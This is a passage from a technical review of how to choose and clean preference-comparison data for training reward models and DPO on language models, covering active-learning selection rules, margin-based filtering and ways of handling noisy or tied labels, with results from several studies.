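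The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It scored the two responses in each pair, converted the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and sampled a label from that probability. Each batch contained 32 prompts. To measure progress, the team used the newly trained reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 test prompts, then used the simulator to compare each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

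Double Thompson sampling did best, matching what passive exploration achieved with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps collecting information about responses that earlier labels have already shown to be poor, whereas double Thompson sampling compares only responses that might be the best. As the ensemble learns, both responses in a pair will tend to be strong, so many of the later comparisons are probably fairly close. They were useful because the test required the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses, so it had to rank the top few correctly but could be quite wrong about the rest.

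The simulated labels were about as noisy as human ones. The simulator gave the same answer twice on about 62% of pairs, close to the agreement rates among annotators. But the noise followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the learner assumed that same model.

Two years later, much of the same team reported a larger trial in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating it and its reward model after every 64 simulated labels. For each prompt, the algorithm chose from 16 responses the pair on which 100 reward heads disagreed most, which is essentially infomax. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The team also projects that a million labels would match a billion with ordinary RLHF, a 1,000-fold reduction, but this requires extending the ordinary RLHF curve far beyond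 the 200,000 labels tested.

Only part of the tenfold saving in labels comes from selecting pairs. The ordinary RLHF in this comparison collected all its labels on responses from the original model, before any training. The same trial included a fairer baseline, which updated both models as often as the selective method did but picked two of the 16 responses at random for labelling. This baseline did much better than ordinary RLHF. Selecting pairs improved the win rate further, but Asghari and colleagues plot this improvement and don't say how many labels it saved.

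The 2026 trial did not include double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show that infomax now outperforms it. Infomax may waste fewer labels in this setting, though, because the responses come from a model that is improving, so poor responses become rarer.

In one of the team's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." Each head gives two near-duplicates almost the same reward, so the difference between the rewards is close to zero for every head, and the heads barely disagree about it. The running pair would therefore rank near the bottom, although its predicted probability is as close to 50% as possible.

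### Batches that don't repeat themselves

Developers usually send pairs out for labelling in batches, and the pairs that are most informative individually can make a poor batch. In the earlier BALD example, the first label on a pair provided 0.53 bits of information and a second label on the same pair only 0.21. An algorithm that scores all the candidates before any labels arrive would estimate 0.53 bits for each label.

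Melo, Tigas and colleagues found this problem in the dataset of Reddit summaries that Gleave and Irving had used (*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, 2024). Its 92,858 training comparisons cover about 14,000 different posts, and only about 70% of the posts in a typical BALD batch were distinct. BALD did no better than random selection on this dataset with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters, so Gleave and Irving's negative result was not simply due to their small model.

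To spread the labels out, Melo and colleagues add a bonus for unfamiliar prompts. Their method, BAL-PM, repeatedly picks the pair with the highest value of

$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \gamma\left(\log D(x) - \frac{1}{m}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right)$$

Here $U$ is the BALD score and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the bonus. The language model represents each prompt as a point in $m$-dimensional space. $D(x)$ measures how far the prompt is from its nearest neighbours in the whole pool, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of prompts already chosen from that neighbourhood, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. When the algorithm picks a prompt, $n$ goes up for the prompts around it and their bonuses fall, so the next pick tends to come from elsewhere.

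BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit summaries, and about 68% fewer on news summaries that it had not trained on. Both results are based on real people's choices. In further tests, both the BALD score and the bonus appeared to contribute. However, the team measured only how well the reward model predicted held-out labels and did not train a language model with it. The average loss also falls only from about 0.63 to 0.61 over most of the plotted range for the Reddit data, compared with 0.69 for giving each option a 50% chance, so the 33% saving corresponds to a small gain in accuracy at best.

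A D-optimal design avoids repetition without a separate bonus, because a second copy of a pair adds little to the determinant. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including this design and a variant that takes earlier labels into account, using responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, sampled 20,000 candidate pairs, and had an existing reward model label between 125 and 1,000 of them. They then checked how well the new reward model trained on the labels ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was.

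The two D-optimal rules gave the best and most stable results. The other rules included entropy sampling, which picks close calls, and one that picks the pairs with the largest differences in predicted reward. Picking only close calls or only clear ones was not the best approach, which fits the theory that a pair's features matter as well as its probability.

Shen and colleagues also tried asking whether one response suits its prompt better than another response suits a different prompt. These questions made learning more efficient under every rule, most of all under entropy sampling. This is probably because two responses to different prompts are rarely near-duplicates. If their predicted rewards are equal, they are more likely to be good or bad for different reasons.

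### Choosing for the final model

A reward model can be uncertain about things that make no difference to what the language model writes. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, therefore derive a criterion from the quality of the language model after DPO. With $n$ labels, the model falls short of the best one achievable by at most

$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

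where $C$ is a constant. $\Sigma$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the chosen pairs, and $g$ is the gradient of a pair's implicit margin with respect to the model's parameters. It measures which changes to the model the chosen pairs can detect, and $\Sigma^\dagger$ is its inverse, ignoring directions that no pair can detect. $I$ is the Fisher information of the language model's own output, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters affects what the model writes.

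Suppose the model can change in two directions, and $I$ is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Suppose also that there are two kinds of pair, and that a label on the first kind gives one unit of information about the first direction, while a label on the second kind gives one unit about the second. If a share $q$ of labels goes to the first kind, the trace is $4/q + 1/(1-q)$. An even split gives 10. Putting two thirds of the labels on the first kind gives 9, so the same guarantee needs 10% fewer labels. A D-optimal design would split the labels evenly because it weights both directions equally.

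Han and colleagues also prove that no other way of learning from the same labels can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. They assume that the model can represent the ideal answer and that its scores stay within fixed limits.

The criterion does not depend on whether a comparison is close. When scores stay within fixed limits, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the Fisher information of a label also stays within fixed limits, so it affects only the constant. The developer also calculates the design at the reference model, where every implicit margin is zero, so no pair is predicted to be closer than another. The criterion does avoid near-duplicates, because their $g$ is almost zero.

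The design needs no labels to start, so a developer can choose all the pairs in advance. The first language-model test used 175 labels to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. In one version, the algorithm chose 175 prompts out of 1,000, and in another it chose two of eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both versions produced more positive reviews than arbitrary pairs did for the same drift from the reference model.

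The second test used 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Training on 80,400 or 96,480 selected pairs gave a higher win rate, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, than training on the same number of arbitrary pairs. Both tests are useful because they go as far as training a language model. But neither compares the criterion with a D-optimal design or BAL-PM, so they don't show that aiming at the final model is better than choosing varied pairs.

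### A method for near-ties that may not label them

The clearest argument for close calls comes from Zhao and Jun, who want the model to name the better response in every pair. Their design minimises the worst value, over all pairs, of

$$\frac{\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}}{|w^\top d|}$$

where $H$ is the Fisher information from the chosen labels. The top is the uncertainty about a pair's margin and the bottom is the margin itself. A pair with a margin of 0.1 needs an estimate ten times as precise as a pair with a margin of 1, which takes about 100 times as much information.

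Near-ties therefore determine what the model has to learn, but the best labels for learning it may come from other pairs. With a single feature, $d$ cancels from the formula and the worst value is smallest when $H$ is largest. If pairs of every kind are available, the design would label only fairly clear pairs, with $p \approx 0.92$. With many features, some near-ties will be worth labelling because they involve trade-offs that no clear pair can settle.

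Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule that picks uncertain pairs one at a time. They report that their methods beat existing ones on real preference datasets, both in reward model accuracy and in choosing the best of several responses. This is evidence for concentrating on undecided comparisons, but not for labelling every pair whose prediction is near 50%, because their methods also consider how much information each label provides.

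### Confident predictions

The method in Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, is easy to mistake for a search for close calls, because it uses the entropy of the language model. This entropy measures how varied the model's responses to a prompt are. It doesn't measure how close two particular responses are in quality. The algorithm estimates it from eight sampled responses as the average of

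$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

and keeps the prompts with the highest values. It then has the model write two responses to each of these prompts and keeps the pairs with the largest implicit margin, ignoring its sign. These are the pairs on which DPO's implicit preference is most confident.

The purpose is to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. If the annotator agrees with the model, the pair has little effect on training, but if the annotator disagrees, the pair's gradient weight is close to 1. Muldrew and colleagues found many such mistakes among the selected pairs. An algorithm of this kind would skip the running pair and might well select the study pair.

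The method was tested on film reviews with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and on Reddit summaries with an 805-million-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 supplied the labels in batches of 128 and judged the results. The win rates compare the trained model's reviews with those from the model before training, and its summaries with ones written by people. The table gives averages over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Random | Large implicit margin | High entropy, then large margin |
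|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing prompts by entropy alone worked about as well as choosing them at random. Adding entropy to the margin helped a little on reviews when there were more labels, but it did not help consistently on summaries, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone. None of the methods helped in the first batch, as one would expect, because the implicit margins all start at zero.

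Reliable labels probably helped. On a sample of 50 pairs, GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time. With less reliable labels, many of the model's apparent mistakes would really be the annotator's. Suppose the model correctly prefers one response with an implicit margin of 3, and 10% of labels are reversed at random. A correct label then has a gradient weight of about 0.05 and a reversed one about 0.95. On pairs like this, the reversed labels would account for about 70% of the gradient weight.

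### "Random Is Hard to Beat"

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of rule on newer models, choosing high-entropy prompts and then pairs with large implicit margins. It used online DPO, in which the current model writes the responses and a judge labels them during training. The models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each setting.

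The judges included DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a stronger reward model; Beaver, a safety model; and three sizes of GPT-5. The team measured the win rate against the model before DPO, and also measured accuracy on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks to see whether training had damaged the model's general abilities.

Active selection did not consistently improve win rate. With Qwen3-1.7B, it did not differ significantly from random selection under Skywork, and it did worse under DeBERTa and GPT-5-mini. With Qwen2.5-7B, random selection remained competitive whichever size of GPT-5 judged, so weak judges can't fully explain the results. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating also took about 20.2 times as long as with random selection.

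Active selection had one advantage on the benchmarks. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points with Beaver and fell by 0.4 with DeBERTa. The standard deviations were about 16 and 14 points for random selection and less than 1 for active selection, so some, but not all, of the random runs collapsed. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, active selection preserved more accuracy in every model tested, but random selection had higher win rates.

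Oh and colleagues think that modern models already know most of what they need and that their own responses are varied enough for a random pair to be useful. A model's responses to a prompt may instead be so alike that all pairs are about equally informative and no rule can find a much better one. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

These results also don't show that active learning fails in general. Oh and colleagues point out that they tested only one selection rule and two sources of prompts, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. The rule favours confident predictions, so they didn't test selection by close calls, ensemble disagreement or D-optimal designs. Their training also differed from that of the 2024 trial. Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original model after each batch and trained for 50 or 70 passes over the data, while the online version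 keeps updating one model.

### Large gaps and two meanings of "infomax"

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine selection rules on the UltraFeedback prompts. Thirty language models of very different sizes wrote the candidate responses, and another language model supplied the labels. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows six of the rules. The DPO column gives the average improvement on four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team treats differences below 0.008 as noise. The last column gives the improvement on RewardBench 2, where the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

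| Rule | Pairs it looks for | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The widest range of possible preferences | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | One that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | 0.120 | 0.339 |
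| DeltaQwen | One response from a large Qwen model and one from a small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The paper's own two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select pairs with large gaps and did well for both DPO and reward models. The pure uncertainty rule did worse than random selection for DPO and matched it for reward models.

This InfoMax differs from the one in the Google trials. It combines separate ranges for the two rewards, as *RewardUQ* does, which is why the running pair's probability could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. If one response were ahead by 3 with the same uncertainty, that range would shrink from 76 percentage points to about 26. The rule therefore favours close pairs, including near-duplicates, whereas Asghari and colleagues' method would score near-duplicates at almost zero. The poor result is evidence against this way of measuring uncertainty more than against labelling pairs that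 an ensemble disagrees about.

Double Thompson sampling also did worse than random selection here, although it was the best method in the 2024 trial. It picked out strong responses, but Melikidze and colleagues found that two strong responses gave DPO too little contrast to learn from. In the 2024 trial, the labels trained a reward model that only had to pick the best of many responses from one model. A close comparison between two excellent answers is useful for that task, but much less useful for teaching a model what to avoid.

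DeltaQwen, which uses no labels, had the best DPO average. It always records the 32-billion-parameter model's response as chosen and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's response as rejected. At least part of what DPO gains from large gaps must therefore come from the contrast between the responses, since the labels are almost entirely predictable. A pair can be good training data even if labelling it provides hardly any information. But DeltaQwen did poorly for reward models and lost much of its advantage under two alternatives to DPO.

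### When selection pays

Whether to use active learning depends first on the price of a label. Suppose a label costs $c$, selection costs $s$ per label, and selection reduces the number of labels by a share $f$. The developer saves money if

$$s < \frac{f}{1-f}\,c$$

Melo and colleagues report needing 33% fewer labels, so selection saves money only if it costs less than half as much per pair as labelling. Spending 20 times as long on each cycle makes little sense if an automatic judge answers in a second, but the cost of that extra time could be trivial compared with a medical expert's fee.

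The advantage of choosing pairs also depends on the number of labels. With very few, the scoring model has had too little training to choose well, as in the first batch for Muldrew and colleagues. With a fixed pool, the advantage disappears once every pair is labelled, because all methods then give the same dataset. It can persist if the developer keeps generating new responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the saving from double Thompson sampling grew with the number of labels.

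The candidates have to differ in ways that matter, and 16 responses from one model may contain few of the large gaps that are common in a pool from 30 models. Some rules also benefit from frequent retraining. The D-optimal rules of Shen and colleagues did better with small batches than with large ones, although the other rules showed no clear trend. A developer with a human labelling contract may not be able to retrain after every 125 labels, and would then need a rule that either spreads out a large batch or chooses all the pairs in advance.

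Most of the evidence comes from simulated annotators, and the simulator often judges the final model too. Oh and colleagues found that when DeBERTa filled both roles, models often won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on the benchmarks. A trial that measured only the win rate would have counted those models as successes.

Simulated annotators also don't get tired, misread long answers or need more time for hard questions. Melo and colleagues used human labels, as did Han and colleagues in their Anthropic test, but people had labelled those pairs before any algorithm chose among them. People appear to be less reliable on close comparisons, as OpenAI's researchers were when both summaries came from the same model. If annotators are given only the hardest comparisons, their labels may be less accurate than the ones in these trials, and a saving of a third could shrink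 or disappear.

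## Reward models trained on clear, ambiguous and mislabelled pairs

Much of the case for treating close comparisons as noise comes from the experiment by Wang and colleagues that produced the running and study pairs. They sorted a whole dataset by margin and trained a separate reward model on each part.

### Sorting a dataset by margin

Wang and colleagues set aside a tenth of Anthropic's roughly 170,000 comparisons for validation and trained ten reward models on the rest. Each model had seven billion parameters and saw the same pairs in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average margin was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response above the chosen one, even though they had been trained on the annotator's label.

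To find out what the margins meant, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on, and divided them by margin into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest margins, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. Each group is only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% describes the very bottom of the ranking, where the labels are mostly wrong by GPT-4's standard, and not every pair below zero.

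The ten models disagreed most about the pairs at the two extremes. Their margins had a standard deviation of 0.22 on the running pair and 0.75 on the study pair. On a pair in which one response refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the other reveals it, the average margin was 9.16 and the standard deviation was 0.99. An acquisition function that ranked pairs by this spread would pick the address pair first. Labelling it again would be pointless, because margins of 8 and 10 both correspond to a probability above 99.9%.

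The team then split the training set into tenths of about 15,000 pairs and trained a new reward model from scratch on each one.

| Training pairs, from lowest margin to highest | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| 20–40% | About 50% |
| 40–90% | Clearly better than guessing |
| Highest 10% | Better than guessing, but not the best |

Labels on close pairs could still contain some information, even given the result in the second row. Suppose the 54.4% agreement means that 45.6% of the labels near zero are reversed at random. A label on a close trade-off then provides $(1 - 2 \times 0.456)^2 \approx 0.8\%$ of the information that a correct label would. 15,000 such labels would therefore provide about as much information as 120 correct ones, from which a reward model would learn very little.

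When the reward model was trained on the clearest tenth of pairs, its training loss quickly fell towards zero while its validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues think these pairs contain simple surface patterns that a model can use to predict the labels without learning anything more general.

### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to flip suspect labels. When Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the lowest fifth, the models trained on those pairs became much more accurate. The researchers take this as further confirmation that the labels were wrong, but the mathematics nearly guarantees the improvement. If a reward model fits a set of labels, reversing the sign of all its scores makes it fit the flipped labels equally well. So if one tenth of the data produces a model with 40% accuracy, the same tenth with flipped labels should produce one with about 60%,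 whatever the reason for the original 40%.

Soft labels tell the model to be less certain. With a smoothing parameter $\alpha$ and a margin $\Delta$, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log \sigma(\Delta) - \alpha \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The soft-label loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the weight given to the reversed preference. For $\alpha = 0.1$ this is about 2.2, and training does not push the scores of the two responses further apart than that. Soft labels helped most on the clearest tenth of pairs, where they slowed the fall in the loss. They also limited the damage from the lowest tenth, but had almost no effect on pairs between 30% and 40% of the way up the ranking. Softening a label changes how far apart training pushes the two scores, but adds no information about which response is better.

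The third repair, an adaptive margin, requires a larger reward difference on clearer pairs. The loss is usually $-\log \sigma(\Delta - \hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average margin from the ten models. Before training, when $\Delta$ is near zero, a pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(\hat\mu)$. This is 0.003 for the study pair, 0.5 for the running pair and almost 1 for the address pair, so the margin should also reduce the influence of suspected errors. Wang and colleagues found that the margin helped on nearly all the data, but only slightly on very clear pairs.

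The margins can also come from a separate model. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade how much better each chosen response was than the rejected one and used the grades as margins. Accuracy on Anthropic's test set rose from 60.8% to 61.7%.

### How a minority view can look like an error

The results for the lowest fifth could arise even if every label recorded the annotator's real preference. Suppose every pair has a long answer and a short one, 80% of people prefer the long one, and one person labels each pair. The ten models learn that long answers are better, so the 20% of pairs where the annotator chose the short answer get negative margins. A new model trained on only those pairs learns that short answers are better and agrees with 20% of the validation labels. Flipping the training labels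 raises agreement to 80%. If GPT-4 also chooses long answers, it disagrees with all the original labels on those pairs.

Some labels in Anthropic's dataset are plainly wrong, as the study pair shows. But the dataset also mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a refusal can rightly be preferred in one part and rejected in the other. A negative margin means that a label goes against the pattern in the rest of the data, but the label may still be correct.

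The validation set has the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained models on the full dataset, with and without the repairs. They scored each model against the original validation labels, against GPT-4's labels, and on only the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed. On the original labels, the model trained without repairs and the one with only an adaptive margin did best. On the other two measures, the accuracy of those two models fluctuated, while models trained on flipped or softened labels were more stable. They conclude that the model trained without repairs had overfitted to noise.

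However, no model can predict random mistakes on pairs it has never seen. The ordinary model's advantage on the original labels probably comes from patterns that the annotators of both sets share. These could be mistakes, such as the crowd workers' liking for links that don't work, or preferences that GPT-4 lacks. Flipping the labels removes both. The methods also differed mainly on validation pairs with low or near-zero margins, whose labels are in dispute, so the choice of labels largely determines which method does better.

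Reinforcement learning provides a somewhat more independent test. The team trained language models against each reward model, without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The drift grew rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model and the one with only an adaptive margin, but it grew steadily with the models trained on flipped or softened labels. GPT-4 judged that every repair, including the adaptive margin alone, clearly improved responses to harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller. The evaluation used only 100 prompts of each kind.

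Training a reward model on only one tenth of the data also doesn't show what that tenth adds to the other nine tenths. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' reward model became less accurate when they removed low-confidence labels.

### Difficult examples in cleaner data

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) viewed difficult examples much more favourably. They trained RoBERTa, a text classifier, on four language tasks and recorded the probability it gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. They called each example's average probability its "confidence" and the standard deviation its "variability".

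Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with high variability ambiguous, but the word has a different meaning for the preference pairs here. The running pair would probably stay near 50% throughout training, so its variability would be low. The study pair would have low confidence and low variability, which they call hard to learn. The Sami pair could have high variability if the model learned some of the language during training.

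The next table shows the accuracy of models trained on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The last column shows their accuracy on a separate collection of similar puzzles.

| Training examples | WinoGrande | Separate test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
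| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7% | 87.6% |

On the separate test, a model trained on the most variable third of the examples beat one trained on the full dataset. But a model trained on only the most variable 17% or less learned nothing and performed at chance. Replacing a tenth of that 17% with easy examples fixed the problem.

The third with the lowest confidence is the closest counterpart to the low-margin pairs in Anthropic's data, yet here it was nearly the best choice. This is probably because WinoGrande's labels are much more reliable, since its creators had carefully checked them. Swayamdipta and colleagues built an error detector by flipping 1% of the labels and training it to recognise the flipped examples from their confidence. It flagged only 31 of WinoGrande's 40,000 examples, compared with about 15,000 of the 500,000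 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When two of the researchers relabelled samples by hand, 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples were wrong or unclear. Whether low confidence picks out useful hard cases or errors therefore depends on how clean the dataset is.

Among SNLI examples labelled by several annotators, people also agreed less where the model's confidence was lower, and variability added little information. The average prediction is therefore more useful than its variability for finding pairs that people disagree on.

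### Two reward models that check each other

Using a reward model to find bad labels is circular, because the model learned from those labels. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Two Minds Better Than One*. They sorted Anthropic's preference pairs by how each pair's loss behaved during training. They then trained reward models on half the data at a time, used each to train a language model, and had GPT-4 compare that model's responses with reference answers. Some of these comparisons were ties.

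| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: wins and losses | Harmlessness: wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Half with low, steady loss | 41% and 22% | 64% and 18% |
| All | 32% and 25% | 40% and 21% |
| Half with high loss and low accuracy | 20% and 30% | 34% and 20% |
| Half with fluctuating loss | 25% and 47% | 23% and 18% |

Removing half the data improved the final model, which is stronger evidence for filtering than a gain in validation accuracy would be. Training on the fluctuating pairs gave poor results, unlike training on WinoGrande's most variable examples. But the three subsets each contain half of the same dataset, so they must overlap, and the last two rows don't cleanly separate mislabelled pairs from ambiguous ones.

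The proposed remedy is to train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the 70% or 80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. Both models receive the pairs in order from easy to hard. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench after training on Anthropic's data, either with the original labels or with 40% of them randomly flipped.

| Method | No added flips | 40% flipped |
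|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| One model that filters its own data | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| One model, easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Two models, filtering but no ordering | 75.1% | 72.3% |
| Two models, filtering and ordering | 77.6% | 74.4% |

A single model that filtered its own data did worse than one that kept all its data and only changed the order. This fits the worry that a model that selects its own data reinforces its own mistakes. It also means that much of the improvement doesn't depend on removing labels.

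A second model can catch mistakes that the first makes by chance, but it can't correct a bias that both learn from the same data. In the example with long and short answers, both models would learn to score long answers higher and would discard the minority's labels. The added noise doesn't test this, because random flips have no pattern for the models to learn. Random flips are also fairly easy to find with one model. With 40% of labels flipped, flipped pairs made up 78% of the highest-loss 40% under an ordinary reward model, compared with 83% for the paired models.

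### How many labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated error rates for five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| Anthropic's dataset | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
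| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |

The differences are very large, but they may reflect the kind of label more than its accuracy. Pan and colleagues score single responses instead of comparing two. The estimate for Anthropic's dataset covers 321,600 items, two for each of its 160,800 training pairs, so Pan and colleagues appear to treat every response as good or bad on its own.

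That would produce false alarms even if every comparison were correct. Suppose the responses in one pair deserve scores of 2 and 1, and those in another deserve 5 and 4. A classifier that classifies every response above 3 as good would disagree with two of the four labels, because the winner of the first pair is worse than the loser of the second. This problem doesn't arise in the three datasets with low estimates, because their labels come from ratings of individual responses.

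Two other estimates of the error rate in Anthropic's dataset are lower, at about 25%. One is the share of pairs with negative margins. The other is calculated from the 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers, and holds only if every pair has a right answer and both groups miss it equally often. If some of the disagreement reflects taste or guessing, neither figure is an error rate.

Pan and colleagues handle noise by training only on data whose labels fit those of similar responses. With 20% of labels artificially flipped, this reduced the squared prediction error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. They tested the method on the three datasets with the lowest noise estimates, but not on the two that seemed to need it most. Like the other filters, it would also discard a consistent minority view.

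### Keeping the strength of a preference

Filtering tries to recover something that the dataset often recorded and the developer threw away, namely how strong each preference was. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank pairs by an outside sign of strength and train the reward model to give larger margins to the stronger ones. For two pairs with margins $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, where the first preference is stronger, the model maximises

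$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1}+e^{\Delta_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2}+1}$$

With a single pair, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. Suppose annotators were unanimous on the first pair and split three to one on the second. Margins of 2 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.78, while margins of 0.5 and 2 give 1.93. The ordinary loss is 0.60 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a model that has learned the preference strengths from one that has reversed them.

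Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref. Using agreement among its four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points, and matched the ordinary model's result with about 30% fewer pairs. Using annotators' own ratings of strength added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications and answer other questions. Measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so the method reduces the number of pairs needed but not the number of labels. It also discards ties, so it can't learn from pairs that split annotators evenly.

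A model can learn from ties if "about equal" is one of the possible answers. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, divide the range of possible margins into seven intervals, from much worse to much better, and learn the boundaries from the data. If the middle interval runs from $-\zeta$ to $\zeta$, the probability that an annotator calls two responses about equal is

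$$\sigma(\zeta - \Delta) - \sigma(-\zeta - \Delta)$$

With $\zeta = 0.5$ and the running pair labelled "about equal", the loss is 1.41 at a margin of zero and 3.07 at a margin of 3, so training pulls the scores together. If the annotator has to choose one response instead, the ordinary loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero and 0.05 at a margin of 3 in favour of the chosen response, so training pushes the scores apart. The forced choice does not record that the two responses are about equally good.

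A Llama model trained with this method on HelpSteer2's graded labels made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for an ordinary reward model. The average margin on its errors was also smaller, at 0.50 compared with 3.83. Some of that difference may be due to scale, because the method penalises large boundaries, which tends to keep all the rewards small.

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ways of using graded labels, such as fixed margins, larger weights for stronger preferences, and soft labels. Across three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks, the main version of their method had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations, and a simpler method did in four. Using the grades therefore seems to matter more than the exact formula. The tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from the ties, because no version was trained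 without them.

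## DPO trained on large-margin and small-margin pairs

The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on Anthropic's closest pairs learned almost nothing. DPO trains the language model without a separate reward model, so researchers can see directly how the choice of pairs changes its responses. Three studies from 2025 tested this, and their recommendations conflict. Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest margins. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective DPO, which drops the pairs that are hardest for a model. Qi and colleagues keep only the hardest tenth. All three report better results than training on the full dataset.

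The table gives their results on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares the trained model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Study | Selector | Measure | Share kept | Trained model | Win rate, selected pairs and all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | An 8B reward model and a 3B model trained with DPO on 2,000 of the pairs | Explicit and implicit margins combined | Largest 10% | Llama-3-8B | 19.1% and 15.3% |
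| Gao and colleagues | Six copies of the model, each trained on half the pairs | Loss on pairs not trained on | Lowest 50% | Mistral-7B | 28.9% and 12.5% |
| | | | | Llama-3-8B | 25.3% and 15.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | An 8B model that had already gone through preference training | Implicit margin | Smallest 10% | Tulu 3 8B | 19.5% and 16.8% |

The studies used different judges and training settings, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

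### Positive, near-zero and negative margins

The most direct test of close pairs is a smaller experiment by Deng and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time from three datasets and had GPT-4 judge the results. They took the explicit margins from Skywork, an 8B reward model. For the implicit margins, they trained a 3B model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and measured how far its log-probabilities moved.

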